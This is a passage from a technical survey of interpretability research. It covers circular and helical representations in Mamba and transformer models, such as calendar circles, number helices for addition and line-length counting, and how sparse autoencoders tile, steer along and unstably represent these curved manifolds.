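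The rates depend on the token. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) explains that Mamba keeps one matrix, A, fixed and calculates a step size, Δ, from each input. For a number in the state whose entry in A is −1, λ = e^(−Δ), so a token with Δ = 0.01 leaves 99 per cent of the old value and one with Δ = 3 leaves 5 per cent. The rates also differ between layers. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) found that layers 16 and 17 of one model tend to retain information for a long time, and that their step sizes helped predict how long people spend reading each word.

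This design rules out some of the dynamics of older networks. If the input to a layer stays constant and every λ is below 1, each number settles at bu/(1 − λ) regardless of its starting value, where bu is what the input adds at each step. A single layer therefore cannot keep a choice in one of two attractors, as the two-neuron circuit does. Any information it holds fades, at best slowly. A whole model can do more, because it has many layers and receives its own output as input.

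The fixed size of the state also limits how much a model can store. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied a task in which a model sees pairs of tokens and must later complete a pair from its first token. Mamba learned something like a linear hash, which gives each token a compressed code and gives similar tokens similar codes. The memory required grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so increasing the vocabulary from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles it. This resembles superposition more than an onion code, because it fits many tokens into few dimensions by using overlapping directions.

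Researchers have started applying feature methods to these models too. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare a small Mamba model with a small transformer, and treats it as an open question whether a fixed-size state changes the concepts a model learns. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies them to the recurrent state itself. This matters because a dictionary for a layer's output could miss information that the state holds for later tokens.

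The best evidence from intervention so far comes from *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), which reports that steering Mamba models through certain subspaces consistently improved their benchmark results. It also introduced a redesigned model that did better still, but the redesign combined several changes that were not tested separately, so its success is weaker evidence about the subspaces. Nobody in these studies has explained a state-space language model as fully as the sentiment GRU or the Sokoban network. Csordás and colleagues suspected that such models could also learn an onion code but did not test this.

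## Circles and curves in transformers: calendars, addition and line breaks

A transformer's residual stream can contain the same shapes found in the activity of a brain or a recurrent network, although a transformer has no single recurrent state in which researchers could search for fixed points. Researchers have found circles for days and months, a helix for numbers and a twisting curve for the length of a line of text. Finding a shape does not show how a model uses it. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has a circle of months but works out dates with ordinary addition.

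### Adding on a clock

The idea that transformers compute with circles comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, just as four days after the fifth day of one week is the second day of the next. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 113 turn each number into an angle and add the angles.

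With seven numbers, neighbours on the circle are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7 degrees. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2.

The network stores an angle α as the point (cos α, sin α), so adding α and β means computing

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Every term on the right multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other. A weighted sum cannot do this, just as a weighted sum of colour and shape cannot give exclusive-or, so the network needs its nonlinear parts for this step. Choosing the answer is then linear. A candidate answer with angle γ gets the score

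cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ = cos(α + β − γ)

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

With 113 numbers, a single circle would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The networks therefore use several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds, so that two answers close together on one circle are far apart on another. With seven numbers, circles at one, two and three times the basic speed would give the right answer a total score of 3 and every wrong answer −½. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) puts the number of speeds in the networks of Nanda and colleagues at three to eight.

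Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and removing particular frequencies from the network's activity. They also used it to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, seemingly suddenly, begins to solve new ones. The circles had been growing stronger gradually, and training later removed what the network had memorised.

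In the same year, Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can use the circles differently, depending on the training settings. They called the algorithm described above the clock and the other the pizza. In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between 5 and 4 lies inside the circle at 231.4 degrees, and doubling this angle gives 462.9 degrees, as before. The method is less reliable when two numbers are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre and its angle is hard to read. A list of the features that represent the two inputs would look the same for both algorithms.

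### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in large language models, which have less reason to develop them because they learn from ordinary text. They grouped similar atoms of sparse autoencoders and looked at the activity each group could rebuild. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's activity, and the months did the same in another's.

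They treat each circle as one two-dimensional feature because it does not split into two simpler ones. The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Both coordinates are also nonzero at most points, so they are not separate features that occur only at different times.

Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" to find out whether they use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too.

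The researchers then moved a model's activity at the day's token to another day's ideal position on the circle while the model was answering, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the layer's entire activity at that token with activity from a question about the other day. They also moved the activity to points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mostly on the angle, as expected if the angle identifies the day.

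It is less clear whether positions between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activity towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt this interpretation. Times of day shifted the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as far.

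They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together and did not move them into the gaps between days.

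Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. The fly's compass differs because its bump of activity can rest at any angle. But days are also separate in language, so the result does not show that curves for continuous quantities have similar gaps.

### A helix for ordinary addition

As numbers increase, their last digits repeat in a cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent a number *a* as a combination of nine values: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix, because a straight line combined with just one circle would make an ordinary helix.

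Different periods T are useful for different distinctions. On the circle with period 100, the numbers 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart with period 10 and on opposite sides with period 2. To add 6 and 8 on the circle with period 10, a model would add 216 and 288 degrees to get 504 degrees, or 144 degrees after a full turn, which stands for a last digit of 4. On the circle with period 100, it would add 21.6 and 28.8 degrees to get 50.4 degrees, which stands for 14.

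To test whether GPT-J, one of the models, uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it one problem while replacing its activity for the number a with activity for a different number. They then measured how much this raised the score of the other number's answer. In the following table, the replacement is either the complete activity, its first nine principal components, or the nine values of the helix:

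| Task | Complete activity | Principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solving x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix works better than the principal components for addition and subtraction, but worse for the other three tasks. The model's representations of numbers therefore probably have some structure that the helix leaves out. Even solving x − a = 0, where the answer is just a, seems to use that structure.

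In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as evidence for the clock algorithm, but they could not find the multiplications it requires. They therefore did not show how the MLPs compute the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b.

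### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found much of the missing step in Llama-3.1-8B, and the finding changes how to interpret the calendar circles. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the periods it uses for ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway around the circle of months.

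The best evidence comes from exchanging activity between tasks. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied activity from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it answered 14 rather than naming a month. Copying in this direction produced the expected sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting those in which the model answered 114 instead of 14. The model also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both mean September and would be the same point on a circle with twelve positions.

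The inputs combine at the last token in layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. This fits the earlier interventions, because Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token that names the day or month. Their change set the starting date but did not test how the model adds to it.

Just 28 MLP neurons at layer 18 do most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. When the researchers set these neurons to zero, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they kept these 28 and set the layer's other MLP neurons to zero, accuracy fell only to 86 per cent. The neurons form groups with different periods, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that group's circle.

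As described earlier, each gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends on the starting date and the other on the number to add. One neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its other reading responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The clock algorithm requires products of this general kind. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February, and other models may add differently.

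### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. A language model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends, but its input doesn't include the number of characters in each token. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model predicted the line breaks well by the third line.

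In the paper's main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42, so 8 characters are left. The next word is "aluminum", which takes up 10 characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. The model correctly predicts a line break, with a probability of 0.79. To do this, it has to combine the current character count, the line width and the length of a word it has not yet written.

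When the researchers averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of its variance. A linear probe on an early layer still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own might suggest that the model represents the count along a single direction. A linear probe can work on a twisting curve if the curve also advances steadily in one direction, as a helix does.

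The researchers also trained a dictionary of features and found ten that represent the count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count increases. The features tile the curve much as head-direction cells tile their ring. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them.

The count comes from several attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each weight earlier tokens separately. Five heads in the first layer contribute most to it. Each attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then switches to the most recent tokens, and different heads switch at different points. Together they estimate how many tokens the line contains, multiply by about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output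 lies nearly on a straight line, so the curve appears only when the outputs are added. These heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and heads in the next layer help raise it to 0.97.

### Finding the space left and deciding

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the line breaks. To calculate how much space is left, it has to compare this width, w, with the current count, i. An attention head does this by calculating a query vector from the current token and a key vector from an earlier token. The larger their dot product, the more the head attends to the earlier token.

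If the count and the width each lay along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to their product, i × w. At a count of 45, it would be twice as large for a width of 100 as for a width of 50, although the wider line has far more space left. The head therefore could not use the dot product to detect a nearly full line.

A circle solves the problem. Suppose each character advances the angle by 2 degrees, and the head rotates the count by an extra 10 degrees. The dot product is then

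cos(2(i + 5) − 2w)

with the angle in degrees. It is largest when w − i = 5, whatever the line width. The head therefore attends most strongly to the line break when five characters are left. The peak in this example is broad, since the dot product is still 0.87 with 20 characters left, but the extra twists of the real curve make it narrower.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in this way. The curves for count and width start out unaligned, and the head's weights line up each count with a slightly larger width. One such head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, so its output alone can't distinguish them. The model therefore uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but their combined outputs form a two-dimensional curve on which the different amounts of space are evenly spread out.

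In the last step, the model compares the space left with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in subspaces that are almost at right angles. Each combination therefore has its own position, and a flat boundary separates the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If the model added both numbers along the same direction, 8 characters of space and a 10-character word would give 18, and so would 10 characters of space and an 8-character word, even though only the first case needs a line break.

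The researchers tested this boundary on real text using only three dimensions. It had an AUC of 0.91, so in 91 per cent of random pairs, a token followed by a line break scored higher than one that was not. Some of the errors arise because the model cannot always predict the next word.

### Interventions and a visual illusion

Several interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace for the character count from an early layer, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. Replacing the average activity for a count of 42 with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line, even when they edited only the six dimensions of the curve. Editing the two dimensions for the space left on the line had a similar effect.

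The researchers then used what they had learned to disrupt the model's line-break predictions. In records of changes to code, the characters "@@" mark a place where a new count can begin, and some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose about aluminium, without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model stopped predicting the line break reliably.

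Most of the 180 other character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were generally symbols from code, and pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. The experiment is especially good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers used it to predict a new mistake, and they could not have predicted the effect of "@@" from an explanation that merely fitted the model's correct answers.

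The account still leaves out how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, and how it handles multi-token words and uncertainty about the count.

### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues describe the same mechanism in two ways. In the feature account, features for the current count and the line width activate features for the space left. The space-left features combine with features for the next word to activate a feature that predicts a line break. In the geometric account, attention heads rotate one curve against another, and a plane divides the results.

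The researchers needed the features to discover the mechanism. They had first tried probes and interventions alone, but failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They did not know that the model keeps the line width separate from the current count, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. The features revealed both facts, although the researchers understood the features' purpose only after testing them on text with known line widths. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on other models, similarly reports that automatically generated labels for features often left out their role in counting.

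The geometric account is much shorter than the feature account. If ten count features interact with ten width features, describing one attention head takes up to 100 connection strengths. One sentence can describe the same head as a rotation with an offset, which also explains why the head works at every line width. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of the feature account a "complexity tax". They also suggest that the features and their connections could together describe the count completely, apart from reconstruction error. In the formula QAQᵀ, the curve shows a simple pattern in A that is hard to notice when reading A's entries one by one.

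However, researchers can draw such a curve only if they know which quantity it represents. Character counts are easy to measure, but the model's choice of "aluminum" as the next word has no obvious scale. Gurnee and colleagues relied on features alone for that part of the computation.

### Why the representations bend

A curve could simply result from a model placing similar things close together. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) turned this idea into a theorem in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a feature as a set of values, such as years or colours, with a distance d between them. They assume that each value z corresponds to a vector φ(z) of length 1, and that the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on their distance, so that φ(z) · φ(z′) = g(d²), where g falls as d grows.

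The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their dot product. Since g(0) = 1, for a small step this gives

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

Every small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step between values. Adding up small steps gives the same ratio for longer distances along the curve, however much it bends. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

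The theorem allows bending but does not require it. Modell and colleagues suggest that models bend their curves because this lets later layers read more from them. If z runs from 0 to 1 and a model stores only z, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily as z increases. If the model also stores z² along another axis, a linear readout can compute z − z², which is largest in the middle. If z tracks the date across the twentieth century, this readout could respond more to the 1950s than to the 1900s or 1990s. Nonlinear mixed selectivity has the same advantage in the prefrontal cortex.

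Some of the shape may come directly from the text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Suppose the same is true of the seasons, and that each season has a similarity of 1 to itself, ½ to its neighbours and 0 to the opposite season. Subtracting the average similarity of ½ leaves ½, 0 and −½. These are the dot products between four points spaced 90 degrees apart on a circle of radius √½, so the circle can arise without any calculation with seasons.

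The general proof uses the same mathematics that explains phantom oscillations in principal component analysis, with the gap between two months instead of the gap between two moments. The slowest waves form the circle, and faster ones add ripples in further dimensions. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the curve is open.

Karkada and colleagues proved this for simple word embeddings and found similar shapes in large language models. When they deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" also co-occur with the months, which was enough to recover the months' order. This helps explain how Llama can have a circle of months without using it to add.

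Character counts probably need a different explanation, since a count of 42 is not a word that appears near other words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a compromise between precision and space. Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to distant counts, but this takes many dimensions. With only six, the similarities cannot all be right. If we keep three circles at one, two and three times the basic speed, for example, the similarity between two points separated by an angle δ is

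⅓(cos δ + cos 2δ + cos 3δ)

It falls from 1 to about −0.44 at 75 degrees, climbs back to just above 0 near 130 degrees, and falls again. The researchers found the same kind of rise and fall in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours along the sequence and repelled all the others.

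## What sparse autoencoders do with curved structure

The features that tile the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku are pieces of a single curve, but standard dictionary training does nothing to keep such pieces together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders preserve curved shapes but spread each one over many overlapping atoms, so someone who reads the atoms one at a time is unlikely to notice the curve.

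### Activity as a sum of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues model a network's activity as

h = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

where each m is a point on a different manifold, and only a few manifolds contribute at a time. One might be a circle of weekdays and another a curve of temperatures. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the sum reduces to the one in the linear representation hypothesis. The model is close to Olah's broader definition of a feature. Bhalla and colleagues use it because it allows exact statements, and do not claim that real networks obey it.

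A dictionary can represent a manifold in three ways. In capture, a small group of atoms spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the autoencoder uses the same group for every point on it. In shattering, each atom covers only one region of the manifold. In dilution, several redundant atoms are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

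### Seven weekdays in three atoms or seven

Suppose the weekdays lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at 51.4. Two directions span the circle's plane, so Bhalla and colleagues count two atoms for a circle. But the strengths in a sparse autoencoder cannot be negative, so two atoms can only rebuild points that lie between them. Covering the whole circle takes at least three. If they point to 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the following strengths rebuild every day exactly:

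| Day | Atom at 0° | Atom at 120° | Atom at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Friday | 0 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Saturday | 0.34 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Sunday | 1.07 | 0 | 0.90 |

The first atom points exactly at Monday, but it is active on five days and most active on Sunday and Tuesday. To someone who inspected only that atom, it would look like a vague or polysemantic feature. Identifying the day requires comparing the strengths of all three atoms.

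A dictionary could instead have seven atoms, each pointing at one day and active only on that day. Every atom would then have a perfect label, but the labels would not show that the days form a circle. That information would remain in the atoms' directions, which have a cosine similarity of 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for days three apart.

The usual sparsity penalty is lower for the seven-atom code. Both codes are exact, but the strengths in the table add up to an average of 1.64 per day, compared with 1 for the seven atoms. The penalty depends on how active the atoms are, not on how many the dictionary contains, so using four more atoms is a disadvantage only if they are needed to represent something else.

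A diluted code might use fifteen atoms for the same circle. One could be active from Saturday to Monday, another from Sunday to Tuesday, and a third on Mondays and also in January. These atoms would be hard to label, and there would be no small group of them to study instead.

### When a small group of atoms is enough

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture works under three conditions. First, the dictionary must contain k atoms that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace. Second, the absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a sphere. Otherwise, the autoencoder could replace one of the k atoms with a similar atom from outside the group. Third, the autoencoder must reconstruct points on the manifold with little error. The k atoms alone can then reconstruct the manifold almost as accurately as the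 full autoencoder.

The theorem assumes that the right atoms already exist, and it applies to an idealised way of choosing atoms rather than to a trained encoder, so it is little help in predicting what training will produce. It also covers neither of the weekday codes above, since even the three-atom code has similarities of −½.

To study training, the researchers made artificial data from known manifolds. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and Möbius strips, and placed all 48 in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points on four of these manifolds. They trained top-k autoencoders with 512 atoms on this data, with k between 3 and 25. For each manifold, they picked the few atoms that fitted it best and measured how well those atoms could reconstruct it.

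Capture was best when k was about 4. At lower k, unrelated manifolds shared atoms. At higher k, redundant atoms were active at each point and individual atoms became less specific. This result is hard to use for choosing k in a language model, because nobody knows how many manifolds contribute to the activity at each token.

### Dictionaries trained on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues studied a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, by collecting layer 19's activity for nine quantities, including colours, temperatures, ages, years, weekdays and the formality of a text. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder, with 8 or 16 times as many atoms as the activity has dimensions, and focused on those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

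A few principal components described each manifold well, but as the researchers added atoms, the explained variance kept rising until the number of atoms was well beyond the manifold's linear dimension. Because strengths cannot be negative, a circle needs one extra atom, but this correction is too small to explain the result. The researchers conclude that current autoencoders produce diluted codes.

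For example, most of the autoencoders had some atoms that were active for years ending in the same digit and others that carried information about the decade. Each atom is easy to describe, and together they can identify a year, but no single atom reveals that the years lie on a helix.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the original activity. If it rebuilds two points with an error of at most ε each, the distance between them changes by at most 2ε, so a curve in the original activity is still a curve in the reconstruction. They therefore attribute the problem to how the code is organised rather than to anything it has lost, and they do not conclude that sparse autoencoders have failed.

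This defence is sound for points that the autoencoder rebuilds accurately. But 85 per cent is an average over ordinary text, and much of a rare manifold could be in the missing 15 per cent. The argument also covers only the positions of points, so an operation on the curve, such as the rotation that compares the character count with the line width, may still be hard to see in the code.

### Putting the atoms back together

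If the geometry survives in the combined activity of many atoms, researchers need a way to identify which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues found the circles of days and months by grouping atoms with similar directions. But in the seven-atom code, the atoms for Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions, even though they belong to the same circle.

Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which atoms are active together. They used the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Neuroscientists have used it since 2006 to describe joint activity in groups of neurons. It gives each pattern of active and inactive atoms a probability

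p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where sᵢ is 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it is not. The number hᵢ (not to be confused with the activity h) accounts for how often atom i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ measures the connection between atoms i and j that remains after allowing for all the other atoms. If a manifold is captured, its atoms tend to be active together, so J is positive. If it is shattered, one atom's activity rules out the others', so J is negative. Dilution gives a mixture of signs. The method therefore groups atoms by the size of J and ignores its sign.

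The researchers compared five measures on nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperatures. J and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of direction did not separate them. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen the atoms using known labels. They also applied the method without labels to a dictionary of 32,768 atoms. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a group nobody had been looking for, which represents uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping a workaround, because atoms that respond to several unrelated things make the co-activation hard to interpret.

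### Steering along a curve

Tiling also affects steering. Suppose a model's activity is at Monday on the circle, and we try to move it to Thursday by adding the Thursday atom at strength 1. The result is

(1, 0) + (−0.90, 0.43) = (0.10, 0.43)

This point lies halfway between the directions for Tuesday and Wednesday, and less than half as far from the centre as a real day. To reach Thursday, we would also have to remove the Monday atom. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this kind of problem explains why steering with single features is often unreliable.

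They also moved Llama's activity through the average states for successive temperatures, and the model's choice of words changed smoothly between "freezing" and "burning". This shows that the manifold affects the output, but they did not compare this path with a direct route from one end to the other.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues made that comparison in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activity for each answer at layer 28 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activity from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

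Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day. The arrangement of the days in a circle helps to explain the jumps. From Monday to Thursday, two-thirds of the curved path is closest to Tuesday or Wednesday, compared with only 29 per cent of the straight path. In that part of the straight path, the state is at most 0.36 of the radius from the centre.

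The researchers also measured how far the model's outputs strayed from those it produces without steering. Lower numbers are better:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They then reversed the test by choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activity that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages (0.47 compared with 0.24). The search did not use the curve, but it was limited to 32 dimensions of the subspace in which the researchers had fitted the curve, and this limit made a match more likely.

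*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage in the task of making a language model's predictions match a chosen probability distribution. Together, these experiments are good evidence that the shape of a manifold matters for controlling a model, but weaker evidence about how a model computes. Layer 28 is close to the end of Llama's 32 layers, after the model has done much of the work of finding the answer, and Llama adds months in base 10 rather than by moving around the circle of months.

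### Whether manifolds use up the dictionary

Since tiling can lower the training loss, a larger dictionary might spend its extra atoms on manifolds it already represents instead of finding new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analysed this risk by treating training as a decision about where to put each atom. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ atoms, the total loss is

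Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on that feature when it occurs. An ordinary feature with a single direction needs one atom, and more atoms bring no benefit. For a manifold, the loss might keep falling slowly, in proportion to n^(−β).

Suppose there is one common manifold, and that the ith most common ordinary feature occurs with a probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)). Adding an atom to a manifold that already has n atoms lowers the loss by an amount proportional to n^(−(1+β)). Using it for the next ordinary feature lowers the loss by an amount proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The best allocation keeps these two gains equal, so the number of ordinary features found grows as

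i ∝ n^((1+β)/(1+α))

If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below 1 and the manifold takes a growing share of the dictionary. In a simulation with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, a dictionary with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features. Almost all the other atoms went to a single manifold.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of atoms. On some higher-dimensional spheres, the autoencoders could use at least 10,000. But when the distance from the centre also varied, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, or four for a circle.

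A likely reason is that an atom detects activity by the activity's projection onto one direction. If the radius is fixed, a high projection means the point is close to that direction. If the radius varies, a point on the atom's direction has the same projection as a point twice as far from the centre and 60 degrees away, so the atom cannot respond to just one narrow region. Real features usually vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument against the worry.

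They also looked for crowding in existing dictionaries, because thousands of atoms on one simple curve would have nearly parallel neighbours. They found few atoms with such neighbours in dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B, and more in a dictionary for InceptionV1, though those could be duplicates. These results leave the question open. The Llama results show that dictionaries use more atoms on a manifold than its subspace requires, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether this causes the dictionaries to miss rarer features.

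### Atoms that change between training runs

If many sets of atoms can represent the same manifold equally well, which set an autoencoder learns may depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 atoms, trained on activity from an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across runs.

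The three-atom weekday code shows how this can happen even when two runs capture the same geometry. Another run might place the atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets can rebuild the whole plane, but no atom in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any atom in the other. Researchers often require at least 0.7 for a match, so they would count all three atoms as different.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this explanation. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activity. About 52 per cent of the atoms reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable atoms rarely matched one another, but the main axes of the subspace they covered in one run also described the unstable atoms in other runs well.

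An artificial example confirmed that a shared subspace can cause such instability. The researchers created 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the effective dimension of the unstable atoms was about 60 per cent of that of the whole activity space, compared with 80 per cent for stable atoms. This is far more than the two dimensions of a plane, so it does not show that particular circles or curves are responsible.

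Removing the unstable atoms also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable atoms mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words. As a check, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those atoms were stable, but an automatic labelling method could still give many of them convincing descriptions, so a convincing description is not enough to show that a trained model uses a feature.

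In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that in the small language model Pythia-70m, atoms with many close neighbours were more likely to reappear in another training run. They had expected these atoms to be less stable, since training could rotate or exchange them. A stable atom and its match in another run were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. The matches were therefore not due to chance within a shared subspace.

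This counts against tiling as the main cause of instability, because atoms that tile one curve closely should be crowded. Unstable atoms might still share a subspace, since the activity test covered only stable ones. Stability also depended strongly on the settings. About 64 per cent of atoms were stable with k = 64, but only 3.4 per cent with k = 256, partly because most atoms at k = 256 were hardly ever active.

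### Dictionaries of squares

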